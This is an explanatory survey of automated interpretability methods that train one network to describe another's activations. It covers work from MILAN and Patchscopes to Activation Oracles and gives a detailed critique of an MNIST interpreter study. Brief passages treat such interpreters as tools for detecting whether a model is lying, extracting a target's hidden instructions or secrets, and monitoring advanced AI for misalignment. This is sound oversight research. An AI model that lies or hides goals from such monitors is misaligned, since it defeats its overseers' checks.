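# Automated Neural Interpretability: Training One Network to Describe Another's Internal States, from Medical Imaging to Superalignment

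## What does it mean for one network to describe another?

Automated neural interpretability is the use of software to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent, a job researchers once did by hand. In one branch, researchers record the values that the network under study (the target model) computes while it processes an input. They feed these values to a second network (the interpreter), which they have trained to describe in words what they represent. Target models so far range from a small classifier of handwritten digits to commercial language models.

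Networks need describing because their designers specify how they learn but have little say in what they learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

### The numbers inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. A neuron is one small unit of this calculation. It computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and applies a simple function to the result, often one that turns negative values into zero. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are called its activations, and they change from one input to the next even though the weights stay the same.

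Most modern language models are transformers, and in these the activations have a convenient structure. Take the sentence "The river burst its bank". The model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. Suppose that the list has only four entries, and that "bank" starts as (0.2, −1.1, 0.7, 0.0). In the first layer an attention module, which moves information between tokens, brings in something from "river" and adds (0.5, 0.3, 0.0, −0.4). A block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then adds (0.0, 0.6, −0.9, 0.1). The token leaves the layer as (0.7, −0.2, −0.2, −0.3), and the next layer adds to that. This running total is the residual stream. For layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write it as

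$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the total after attention has made its contribution. In "The loan came from the bank" the same token would start from the same four numbers and end up with different ones, because attention would have collected different context.

Nobody could tell from (0.7, −0.2, −0.2, −0.3) that "bank" here means a riverbank. The values came from training the model to predict well, and no designer gave the second entry a meaning. Real lists are also far longer. The digit classifier that Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger (2025) studied in *Neurons to Words* is tiny by current standards, but its first layer produces 1,568 numbers per image, in eight grids of 14 by 14.

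Examining neurons one at a time is of limited help because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, which Feldhus and Kopf (2025) summarise in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, is superposition. Under superposition, a model encodes a vast number of concepts as combinations of neurons, so a single neuron helps represent many concepts. Much research therefore looks for directions in activation space that correspond to concepts. If a direction $\phi$ corresponds to "river", the product $\phi^\top h$ measures roughly how much "river" the activation $h$ contains. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a hypothesis that lacks rigorous proof and may hold for only some concepts. They also note that networks may use concepts for which people have no words,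 which would limit any method that outputs English.

### From probes to trained interpreters

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one chosen property in activations. To build one for the two senses of "bank", a researcher would collect a few hundred sentences, label each by hand, record the activation $h$ at "bank", and fit weights $w$ and $b$ so that $w^\top h + b$ is positive for rivers and negative for money. Many such studies appeared between 2016 and 2019. They showed that activations contain much grammatical and semantic information, but not whether the network uses it. Probes take very little compute to run, and a simple one has little capacity to work out an answer that the activations don't already contain. But Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* (2025) points out that every new property needs a new probe, and that someone has to think of the property beforehand.

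Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) relax that last requirement. An SAE is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a much longer list of components, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers hope that each component will match a single concept, and they label the components afterwards. An SAE can have millions of components, too many for people to label, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to label them. SAEs have had a mixed reception. Feldhus and Kopf cite results from 2025 in which SAEs did worse than linear probes.

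Labelling a component usually means looking at the inputs that excite it, and this technique is older than its use on SAEs. MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, applied it to neurons in vision networks. For each neuron it gathers the 15 images that produce the strongest activation and marks the regions where the neuron was active. Call this set $E$. MILAN then searches for the description $d$ with the highest value of

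$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term favours descriptions that a person would give these regions, and the second penalises phrases that would fit any neuron. The researchers set λ to 0.2. The probabilities come from models trained on about 60,000 human annotations of 20,000 units in seven networks. One neuron in a scene classifier, for example, was active on grass only when animals were nearby, a distinction that a fixed list of object names would miss. On held-out networks, MILAN's descriptions agreed with human ones more closely than those of earlier methods did, though it also described brass instruments as noodle dishes. The researchers presented these comparisons as a sanity check on the method and did not claim direct evidence that it is reliable.

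In 2023 OpenAI did something similar for every neuron in GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-4 received text excerpts with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. A language model acting as a simulator then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from that explanation alone. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

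Part of the trouble seems to come from using single neurons as the unit of explanation. In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report that neurons in one comparison layer scored 0.147 on average (on a more lenient version of the score), while directions optimised to be explainable scored 0.718. They also report that scores fell steeply as the model under study grew. Even a perfect explanation of this type would summarise one neuron's behaviour over many inputs and leave open what the whole network represented while processing a given sentence.

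An automated agent can go further by running experiments. Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, describes work at MIT in which a language model chooses inputs, observes the response, forms a hypothesis and tests it. The researchers built artificial neurons whose behaviour they knew in advance. An agent might try "tree", "happiness" and "car", notice a high value for "car", then compare cars with planes and boats. It might conclude that the neuron selects for road transport, when it actually selects for all ground transport, including trains. The agents outperformed earlier methods but still failed to describe almost half of the test functions accurately. Tamar Rott Shaham, one of the lead researchers, attributed this to too little sampling in the parts of a function with noise or irregular behaviour. A later system, MAIA, gave an agent tools to generate and edit images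 to check whether changing one detail changed a neuron's activation.

A trained interpreter takes the activation itself as input. For the river sentence, a researcher would copy the residual stream at "bank" into the interpreter's computation at a placeholder token (a step called injection) and add a question such as "Which kind of bank is this?" The interpreter can answer because it was trained on many other activations, in the simplest case each paired with a correct answer. It describes in free text what the target computed on one occasion, and it can be asked questions that nobody planned for during training. Anthropic's researchers hope that such models can serve as probes "on demand".

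A flexible interpreter can mislead because it is usually a full language model and can draw its own conclusions. In Anthropic's example, the target's activations encode several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. The interpreter infers this from the facts, and a reader of its description would wrongly attribute the conclusion to the target. Producing an answer also takes more computation than producing the activation did.

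### How the idea developed

The first versions, in early 2024, did not train the interpreter. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) took an activation from one prompt and patched it into a language model processing a different prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", where it replaced the activation at X. The second prompt contains none of the original text, so anything specific to that text has to come through the patched activation. The model may still add knowledge of its own, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. When a model processed "Alexander the Great", last-token activations from successive layers produced descriptions first of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and only later of Alexander. On twelve tasks that tested extraction of facts and attributes, the method clearly beat probes on six and roughly matched them on five, without any training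 data.

SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) followed in March. It put an activation from LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, Meta's language model, back into the same model at a placeholder and prompted the model to summarise the "message" there. In a test on simulated text-adventure worlds, the summaries recovered 60 to 80% of the information about the state of objects, about as much as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. They also tended to add details that were not in the activation. Given an activation that contained only "Mount Everest", the model might go on to mention the mountain's popularity among tourists. Chen and colleagues therefore scored each word by how much its probability fell when they left the activation out.

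In October 2024 researchers began training the interpreter. *Meta-Models* (Costarelli, Allen and Field, 2024) trained Microsoft's small phi-2 model to answer yes-or-no questions about activations from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on subjects such as sentiment and language, and then tested it on whether Llama was lying. The results were encouraging but uneven. An interpreter trained on sentiment alone reached about 75% accuracy, while one trained on sentiment, emotions and language identification did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. In December Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, and a method of training a language model to do it. *Neurons to Words*, published in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, applied a trained interpreter to the digit classifier and called the method "generic"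 and the first of its kind.

Puglisi and colleagues had two uses in mind, medical research and superalignment. Superalignment is the problem of getting AI systems that are more capable than people to act as people intend, when people cannot fully judge their outputs. A true description of such a system's internal states would give its overseers something to check besides those outputs.

### Two meanings of "generic"

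*Neurons to Words* claims that its method can interpret networks of "any architecture and parameter size given sufficient computational resources". This is most naturally a claim about the procedure of collecting activations, pairing them with correct descriptions, and training a language model on the pairs. If the procedure is generic, the same steps will work on an image classifier, a language model or an image generator, with a new interpreter for each. Successes on different kinds of network would be evidence for the claim, but it also matters how much labelled data and redesign each one took.

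A stronger claim is that a single trained interpreter works on many networks, including some whose activations it was not trained on. Success with the recipe gives little reason to expect this. Two networks' activations may be lists of different lengths, and even if the lengths match, the second entry in one list may be unrelated to the second entry in the other. When a Patchscopes experiment uses two different models, Ghandeharioun and colleagues allow for a function that maps activations from one to the other, and that function may itself need training.

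Costarelli and colleagues describe their result as generalisation across model families, and phi-2 and Llama do come from different families. But phi-2 had trained on Llama's activations. The experiment shows that this training method can work when the interpreter is not a copy of its target. It did not test whether the same phi-2 could interpret a third model, so it is not evidence of a universal interpreter. Fine-tuned models, which are existing models given some further training, are an intermediate case. Anthropic's interpreters could answer questions about fine-tuned versions of a target after training only on the original. This is a much easier test than interpreting an unrelated network, because a fine-tuned model presumably keeps much of its parent's internal code.

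## What did the first "generic" interpreter do?

Puglisi and colleagues tested their generic method on the first layer of a small classifier they had trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a language model to list the shapes in an image, given only the numbers from that layer. The study is small enough for readers to follow from start to finish, and they can check some of its published figures with simple arithmetic.

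### The target and its labels

The target network takes a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. Its first layer has eight filters, each a 9-by-9 grid of weights that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The layer sets negative sums to zero and keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which leaves a 14-by-14 grid per filter, or 1,568 values across the eight filters. The second layer has sixteen filters, and the final layer has ten outputs, one per digit. The network classifies 98% of test digits correctly and, judging by the layer sizes, has about 19,000 weights. The interpreter receives nothing from the second and final layers.

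Before training an interpreter, the researchers had to decide what would count as a correct description. They inspected the first layer by hand, using pictures of the filters and DeepDream, a technique that alters an image until it strongly excites a chosen part of a network. They found lines in several directions, corners, textures, curves, ellipses and crossings. From these they settled on seven shapes: diagonal, anti-diagonal, vertical line, horizontal line, checkerboard, ellipse and corner. They reasoned that an interpreter can't be expected to report features that the activations don't contain. This was sensible, but it meant the automated method began with the kind of manual inspection it was supposed to replace.

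The researchers then generated 15,000 synthetic images, each with one to four shapes of random size, position and orientation. The program that drew the images could also write their labels, such as "Image with 3 shapes: 1 corner, 1 vertical, 1 checkerboard". The researchers labelled 100 real digits by hand in the same format and mixed them in, so real digits made up less than 1% of the training data.

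### Activations as text

The interpreter was an ordinary language model, so the researchers wrote the activations as text. The values for one image took up about 20,000 tokens when written as decimal numbers. To shorten the text, the researchers sorted the values into five bins and gave each bin a letter: z for zero, l for low, m for medium, h for high and v for very high. They chose the bin boundaries by judgement, separately for each filter.

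If one filter's boundaries are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and its first six values are 0, 0.13, 0.31, 0, 0.74 and 1.20, those values become "zlmzhv". The letter f marks the start of each filter, so the string begins "fzlmzhv" and continues until all 196 of the filter's values are encoded. The whole image comes to 1,576 characters but only about 1,000 tokens, presumably because the language model's vocabulary has single tokens for some runs of letters.

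The encoding loses detail, since 0.13 and 0.19 would both become l. It also makes the layout of the image hard to recover, because reading the grid row by row puts vertical neighbours 14 letters apart. A vertical line might appear as an h at every fourteenth letter, and the interpreter could not find it by counting tokens, because tokens contain different numbers of letters. The order of the letters technically preserves the spatial information, although Puglisi and colleagues describe this step as stripping it away, and the interpreter has to learn how to recover it.

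Spelling out activations would be impractical for a large target. In a language model with around 8 billion parameters, the residual stream at one token is typically a list of 4,096 numbers, which would take up about 2,600 tokens at the same rate of tokens per value. Mistral 7B, one of the two interpreters in the study, accepts about 8,000 tokens, so it could read the activations of three tokens at one layer. Later interpreters avoid this problem by injecting the whole list of numbers at a single placeholder. Costarelli and colleagues already used injection in October 2024.

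### Training and cost

Mistral 7B has 7.3 billion parameters. The other interpreter, Mixtral 8x7B, has 46.7 billion but uses only 12.9 billion of them for any one token. Each training example consisted of a prompt $p$ describing the task, the eight encoded filters $c_1$ to $c_8$, and the label $l$. The interpreter learned to predict all of these in order. Averaged over examples, training minimised

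$$C = -\Big[\log P(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{8} \log P(c_i \mid p, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}) + \log P(l \mid p, c_1, \dots, c_8)\Big]$$

where $P$ is the probability that the interpreter assigns to the correct text. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the last term adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gives the label a probability of 0.1, the term adds 2.3.

The middle term trains the interpreter to predict which patterns of activation letters usually follow others, without directly involving descriptions. The idea comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), who trained a network only to predict the text of Amazon reviews and found that one of its neurons had come to track sentiment. Puglisi and colleagues hoped that predicting activations would also teach their interpreter about the structure of the target.

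A label is at most a few dozen tokens long and the activations take up about a thousand, so most of the predictions included in the loss are of the letters that represent the activations. The loss fell steadily for both interpreters over two passes through the data, but that is weak evidence that their descriptions were improving.

Training took nine A40 graphics processors two days for Mistral and three for Mixtral, or 432 and 648 processor-hours, even after the researchers had compressed the weights to four bits and restricted training to small add-on matrices. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained an interpreter based on Qwen3-8B, a language model similar in size to Mistral, in 10 processor-hours. They used H100s, which are much faster than A40s, so the ratio of processor-hours overstates the difference between the methods.

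Puglisi and colleagues took the cost of their own work as a sign that an interpreter should grow with the complexity of the system it supervises. That seems to us a poor basis for the conclusion, because the target had about 19,000 weights and the cost came from running a model several hundred thousand times larger over long strings of letters.

### Results on synthetic images

On new synthetic images, both interpreters scored 80% on the researchers' "accuracy (all shapes)" measure. Mistral's F1 score was 0.82 and Mixtral's was 0.71. F1 combines precision (the share of shapes the interpreter named that were in the image) with recall (the share of shapes in the image that the interpreter named).

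These scores are well above chance. If the program chose evenly among the seven shapes, any given shape would appear in about 31% of images, so guessing without the activations would give a precision of roughly 0.31. Mistral's precision was 0.77 and Mixtral's was 0.69. The letters must therefore contain information about the shapes, and the interpreters must have learned to use it.

Some of the other measures add little. BLEU and ROUGE, which score overlap in wording, were around 0.9 for both models, but every label starts with the same stock phrase, so even a wrong list gets some credit. Intersection over union can only measure the overlap between two lists, because the descriptions contain no locations, though the researchers present it as a measure of how accurately the interpreters locate shapes.

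The results table also appears to contain an error that affects the comparison between the models. It lists a "false positive rate" (FPR) for wrongly named shapes and a "false negative rate" (FNR) for missed ones. A shape that is present is either found or missed, so the FNR must equal 1 minus recall. For Mistral that is 1 − 0.8718 = 0.1282, but the table lists 0.1282 as Mixtral's FPR.

| | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
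|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.7727 | 0.6857 |
| 1 − precision | 0.2273 | 0.3143 |
| Recall | 0.8718 | 0.7273 |
| 1 − recall | 0.1282 | 0.2727 |
| Printed as "FPR" | 0.2273 | 0.1282 |
| Printed as "FNR" | 0.3143 | 0.2727 |

All four printed rates match 1 minus precision or 1 minus recall, but 0.1282 and 0.3143 are swapped. 1 minus precision is usually called the false discovery rate, whereas a false positive rate would divide by the number of shapes that were absent. Puglisi and colleagues concluded from the printed figures that Mistral was more prone to name shapes that were not there and Mixtral less prone to miss shapes. With the two numbers swapped back, Mistral is better on both measures. About 23% of the shapes it named were wrong, compared with 31% for Mixtral, and it missed 13% of those present, compared with 27%.

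The researchers do not give the number of test images, so it is hard to judge how reliable this comparison is. The smallest whole numbers that fit Mistral's scores are 34 correct shapes out of 44 named and 39 present. For Mixtral, they are 24 correct out of 35 named and 33 present. The average edit distances, 1.60 and 3.55, would fit a test on 20 images. We are not confident in this reconstruction, because two models tested on the same images should have the same number of shapes present, and larger counts would also fit. But if there were only 20 images, an accuracy of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 92%. The researchers also trained Mistral with a learning rate 80 times higher than Mixtral's, so the gap between their scores may have nothing to do with which is the better language model.

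### Real digits and the question about curves

Handwritten digits have no official list of the shapes they contain, so the researchers compared each description with the image themselves. Mistral at first only continued the string of activation letters. Once the researchers ended the prompt with the opening words of an answer, they judged that it identified shapes correctly in 12 of 20 cases. Mixtral stated how many shapes there were and their types for 18 of 20 images, but that figure counts all usable answers, whether or not they were correct.

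The published examples are less convincing than the totals. Mistral gave two different digits almost the same list of fourteen shapes, including three corners, three horizontals and three diagonals. One list ended with a checkerboard and the other with activation letters ("1hhhv"). Mistral never predicted more than four shapes for a synthetic image, and Puglisi and colleagues attribute the higher counts for real digits to their greater complexity. But the one hand-labelled digit they show is labelled with only three shapes. It seems at least as likely that Mistral was giving a stock response to unfamiliar input.

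The researchers also credit both models with finding crossings. Mixtral listed one for a five and one for an eight, which the researchers locate in the upper left of the five and the middle of the eight, though the descriptions gave no positions. All four shape lists shown for real digits contain exactly one crossing, so an interpreter that added "1 crossing" to every digit would have looked just as accurate. "Crossing" was also not among the seven shapes. The hand-written labels may have included the word, or the interpreters may have supplied it from their earlier training.

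The most ambitious test required Mixtral to count the curves in an image, from zero to five, and explain its answer before giving it. The training labels never mentioned curves. Before training on activations, Mixtral usually replied briefly that there were none. Afterwards, it answered "two" for an image of a zero, citing the shape of an ellipse. Since "ellipse" was a label, this is a plausible but small step beyond the training data. For an image of a six, it answered "six", which was outside the permitted range, and cited a horizontal line and two diagonals as evidence.

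Puglisi and colleagues take the second answer to mean that the interpreter detected the digit's curviness. We would count it as a mistake. The answer explains curves in terms of straight lines, which suggests that the interpreter was reusing vocabulary from its labels. The researchers describe some of its other answers as imitating an explanation. They also report that performance was much worse when the prompt did not remind the model to use what it had learned about the activations.

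Given the short string "fzllzz", the trained Mixtral continued it with realistic activation patterns, as the middle term of the loss had trained it to do. It could also label such a string as coming from a convolutional layer (one built from sliding filters, like the target's). It may have learned this from the task prompt, which training had taught it to reproduce.

### Describing the image or the network?

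Even perfect scores would not have shown that the interpreter described what the classifier does with an image, because the labels describe only the image itself. Suppose the first layer responds only to short edges and nothing in the network represents corners. A corner in the image would still produce two lines of edge responses that meet, and an interpreter could learn to call this pattern "corner". That label would be correct for the image but would wrongly suggest that the network represents corners.

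Interpreters for language models have the same problem, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion: the interpreter reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that text. In the digit study, the interpreter could have answered by reconstructing the image. A comparison with an untrained classifier with random weights would have been informative. That classifier's first layer would probably preserve much of the image too, and if an interpreter found corners there, the classifier could not have learned them.

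The study has no control in which a trained interpreter answers without the activations. Its only baseline is Mixtral before fine-tuning, which extended the synthetic strings with more z's and described five different digits as "10 squares". That comparison shows training taught Mixtral to answer in the right format. The scores on the synthetic images rule out guessing, but the scores on the real digits do not.

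Puglisi and colleagues aim for "high-level explanations that capture the overall reasoning process of the network", but their experiment covered only the earliest step of that process. Knowing that an image contains a horizontal line and two diagonals does not explain why the classifier chose five over six. The classifier makes that choice in later layers, which the experiment did not test. For the medical use that Puglisi and colleagues suggest, the features behind a diagnosis would matter most.

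### Was it the first of its kind?

The main timetable for AAAI 2025 set the full-paper deadline at 15 August 2024, although individual tracks could set their own. By then, Patchscopes and SelfIE had both produced free-text descriptions of a language model's activations without any training. *DeViL* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, September 2023) is an even closer precedent. It trained a small network to convert activations from any layer of an image model into a prompt for a language model, which then wrote a description. Training took 24 hours on one A100 processor.

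DeViL could describe a single location in an image at a chosen layer. For one photograph, it produced "pizza on a wooden table" from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier and "a plate of food at the table" from a lower layer. Its training labels were web captions, so it too learned from descriptions of images rather than of computations. But it covered far more than a first layer and seven shapes. Puglisi and colleagues cite none of these three systems.

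Their claim to have come first is stronger against the trained interpreters for language models, since Costarelli and colleagues and then Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, published after the conference deadline. Spelling out a classifier's activations in letters for a language model to read may well have been new, but researchers had already trained networks to put another network's activations into words.

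### Proposals for scaling up

The researchers end with several suggestions, most of which other groups have since tried in some form, on language models.

- They wanted a larger and more detailed dataset. Karvonen and colleagues trained their interpreters on about a million examples drawn from three kinds of task. They compared mixtures of training data across twelve combinations of model and test, and the full mixture did best in ten.
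- They suggested that a language model could write more natural and varied descriptions. Pan and colleagues did this for their question-answering data: as Barez and colleagues describe it, a commercial language model wrote both the prompts given to the target and the questions and answers about it. Machine-written data has brought problems of its own, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* replaces this dataset with a new one.
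- They expected more capable language models to make more accurate interpreters. Their own results point the other way, though the difference in learning rates makes them hard to read. Karvonen and colleagues trained interpreters as large as Llama 3.3 70B, but each was a copy of its own target, so interpreter and target grew together. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had come closer to testing the idea in early 2024, when they used a 13-billion-parameter model to describe activations from a 7-billion-parameter one and got more expressive descriptions.
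- They proposed training several interpreters in parallel to make descriptions more consistent and complete. The main successors train one interpreter per target. Agreement between several would be limited evidence in any case, since interpreters that learn from the same labels can make the same mistakes.
- They outlined an experiment on Amazon reviews, in which a helper model would label emotions and the interpreter would predict them from a language model's activations, including emotions absent from its training. Costarelli and colleagues had done something close to this before the AAAI paper appeared, using Amazon reviews in six languages and 58,000 Reddit comments that already had emotion labels. They tested for lying and not for new emotions. Adding the review sentiment data consistently helped, while the emotion data sometimes made no difference or slightly hurt.

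Their last suggestion, monitoring advanced AI systems for signs of misalignment, depends on whether these methods work on targets whose activations nobody can label in advance. All the proposals above need a person or a model to supply correct answers. Natural language autoencoders, which Lin and Chanin (2026) have made available on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, don't. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone.

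## How does a language model learn to answer questions about activations?

Researchers teach a language model to read activations much as they teach one to answer questions about photographs. They collect many questions with known answers and adjust the model's weights until it gives those answers. Pan and colleagues drew this comparison when they introduced LatentQA. Nobody can read an answer off a list of 4,096 numbers the way they can from a photograph, so researchers must get the answers from what they know about the text the target model was processing.

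Patchscopes and SelfIE skipped this training and relied on an ordinary language model to interpret a mid-network vector put where a word would normally go. Barez and colleagues describe LatentQA as a remedy for the mismatch between such vectors and the model's usual input, because it trains the interpreter on them.

### One training example

Suppose the target is Qwen3-8B and the text is again "The river burst its bank". A single training example in Karvonen and colleagues' recipe for Activation Oracles works as follows.

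1. The researchers run the target on the sentence and copy the residual stream at "bank" from layer 18, halfway through the network.
2. They write a prompt for the interpreter, such as "Layer 18: ? Is this text about a river?" The question mark after the colon is the placeholder. Five activations would need five placeholders.
3. They run the interpreter on this prompt and inject the activation at the placeholder. The interpreter never receives the sentence itself.
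4. The interpreter assigns a probability to each possible answer. The researchers know that the right one is "Yes", and they adjust the weights to make it more likely.

For an answer made up of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, a question $q$ and activations $v_1, \dots, v_K$, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(a_t \mid q, v_1, \dots, v_K, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

If the correct answer is "Yes", the loss is 0.69 when the interpreter gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 when it gives it 0.9. Unlike the loss in the digit study, this loss covers only the answer, not the activations. In much of the training data described below, the "answer" is a stretch of nearby text, and a falling loss can then mislead. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues warn in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that an interpreter may get steadily better at predicting this text by learning surface patterns,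 without getting better at answering other questions.

The target and the interpreter are nearly the same network. Karvonen and colleagues freeze the target's weights and train a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two small matrices to each frozen matrix. A frozen matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, and an adapter of the size they used (rank 64) adds about 524,000, or 3%. The network produces activations as the target when the adapter is off, and answers questions about them as the interpreter when it is on. The researchers can therefore compute each activation when they need it instead of storing long sequences of activations on disk.

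### Adding the activation to the placeholder

The placeholder already has a state of its own by the time the activation arrives, because the interpreter has processed it through two layers. Call this state $h$ and the target's activation $v$. Karvonen and colleagues combine them as

$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. Take $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0, 0.2)$. The length of $h$ is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ and the length of $v$ is 0.2. Dividing $v$ by its length gives $(0, 1)$, multiplying by 5 gives $(0, 5)$, and adding $h$ gives $h' = (3, 9)$.

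Without the rescaling, the result would have been $(3, 4.2)$, a change that might barely affect the interpreter's output. Activations from different layers differ in size, and the researchers also wanted to inject other vectors, such as the difference between two models' activations on the same text, so they put all of these on one scale by matching their lengths. This discards each vector's original length, so $(0, 0.2)$ and $(0, 200)$ lead to the same $h'$. An interpreter that receives the difference between two models' activations can therefore learn the direction of the change from this vector but not its size.

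Pan and colleagues used a simpler method, replacing the placeholder's state with the activation after the interpreter's first layer. Karvonen and colleagues suspected that injecting it after the second layer would work better when using an adapter. It did for Llama 3.3 70B, where injection after the first layer gave a training loss about 10% higher and scores 1 to 11% lower on three tests. The two smaller open models had about the same training loss with either layer.

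However, replacement caused trouble at the second layer. During training, the placeholder's own state, just before the activation overwrote it, grew to 100,000 times its original length, compared with 20 times after the first layer. The researchers switched to addition because of this growth, but they don't explain why it happened. A plausible reason is that replacement discards the old state, so a very large value there has little effect on the loss and training doesn't keep it small. Addition keeps the old state in the calculation.

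They did not publish a direct comparison of accuracy between addition and replacement. Their version for Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial Anthropic model, kept replacement at the first layer and trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Bauer and colleagues tried replacing the placeholder's starting vector on Qwen3-8B, as natural language autoencoders do. Every such run did significantly worse than addition, though they ran no formal comparison. They suggest that the residual stream points in quite different directions before the first layer than it does later on, so a mid-network vector fits in poorly there. Addition looks like the safer choice for open models of this size, but the Claude result suggests that replacement can work when the rest of the training suits it.

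### The training mixture

Karvonen and colleagues combined three tasks into about a million examples.

| Task | Examples | Text given to the target | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Invented conversations with an assistant under instructions | A language model, which also wrote the instructions |
| Classification | 336,000 | Reviews, factual statements and other short texts | Labels in seven existing datasets |
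| Context prediction | 600,000 | Web pages and chatbot conversations | The neighbouring words |

The system-prompt questions come from Pan and colleagues' LatentQA dataset. Suppose a hidden instruction tells the assistant to talk like a pirate, and the user then asks how to boil an egg. The interpreter gets the question "What is the assistant's tone?" In some examples its activations come from the instruction itself, which makes the question easy. In others they come only from the user's message, or from that message and the reply. The user's message doesn't mention pirates, so when the interpreter gets activations from that message alone, it can answer only if attention carried information about the instruction forward to those tokens.

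The classification tasks cover the truth of simple statements, relations between facts, sentiment, gender, whether one sentence follows from another, names mentioned in a text, and verb tense. Each of the seven sets supplies 48,000 examples. For "The city of Paris is in Italy", the question might be "Is this statement true?" and the answer "No". A language model wrote around 20 phrasings of the question for each task. The researchers take the activation from a random position near the end of the text, because always using the same position made the interpreter brittle. Two-thirds of the examples contain only one activation, because an interpreter given the whole sequence can often reconstruct the text and classify that.

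Context prediction needs no labels. The researchers pick a token, or several in a row, and ask the interpreter for the words that came before or after. For the activation at "bank" in the river sentence, the answer to "Can you predict the previous 3 tokens that came before this?" would be "river burst its". The input and the prediction are each 1 to 20 tokens long according to the main text of the paper, but 1 to 50 according to its appendix. Anthropic compares the task's role to that of pre-training for ordinary language models, since any text will do and text is plentiful.

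The training activations come in equal shares from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target, which for Qwen3-8B means layers 9, 18 and 27. The oracles could also answer classification questions about activations from depths of 33% and 66%, which they had not trained on, but did much worse at 0% and 10%. Early layers contain less of the relevant information and were also absent from training, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The researchers used 50% depth for most tests. Activations from 75% depth gave lower scores on tests of whether an oracle could extract a target's secrets.

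The dataset contains about 65 million tokens, or 65 per example. Training took 10 hours on one H100 processor for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Google's Gemma-2-9B. Llama 3.3 70B took 90 processor-hours on H200s, which are H100s with more memory. That is nine times the processor time Qwen3-8B needed, for a model nearly nine times as large, so training time seems to grow roughly in proportion to the size of the target model. These figures cover only the training run. Labelled data can cost more than computing time. The researchers spent about $1,000 on written explanations of 45,000 SAE components for a possible fourth task, then dropped the idea after mixed results.

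### Does variety help, or just more data?

The researchers compared an untrained model with oracles trained on system-prompt questions alone, on those plus classification, and on the full training mixture. The oracles trained on the full mixture scored best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, and were within the margin of error of the best in the other two. But each addition to the mixture also increased the number of examples, from 64,000 to 400,000 to a million, so the improvement could have come from the amount of data alone.

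To separate the two, they trained another oracle on Qwen3-8B with 400,000 examples drawn at random from the full mixture. About 240,000 of these were context prediction examples, and about 160,000 came from the other two tasks. This oracle did better on most measures than the one trained on all 400,000 system-prompt and classification examples, even though it had seen far fewer questions like those in the tests. The oracle trained on the full million examples did better still.

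This is good evidence that context prediction is worth including, but weaker evidence that variety itself helps. The experiment added only one task, on one model, and context prediction may simply be better training data than yes-or-no questions. Training an oracle on 400,000 examples of context prediction alone would have helped settle this, but the researchers do not report doing so. They also kept their first guess at the proportions of the mixture.

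The benefit of the extra tasks varied a lot between models. On Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions did poorly at finding a target's secret word or recalling invented biographies, and adding the other tasks helped a lot. On the Gemma and Llama tests, the same narrow training already came close to the best earlier methods that use a model's internals, but its results depended heavily on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). When the oracle had to name the user's gender, the best learning rate gave 91% accuracy and the second best gave 65%. Training on the full mixture was much less sensitive to this setting. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the choice of training data made no clear difference on the biography test, perhaps because so much else about its training differed.

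Context prediction, which contributed so much in the ablation, may also be partly responsible for answers that reveal little beyond the text. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found that the published Qwen3 oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently false when they pressed for specifics. They attribute many of the apparent successes to text inversion, which is easy for an oracle trained mostly to recover nearby words.

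### Better questions and more layers

Bauer and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the data. They objected that the LatentQA questions concern details of a complicated prompt, which may be impossible to recover from the activations, and that the questions are about text someone else wrote rather than the target's own reasoning. They also objected that an outdated model, OpenAI's o1, wrote the questions.

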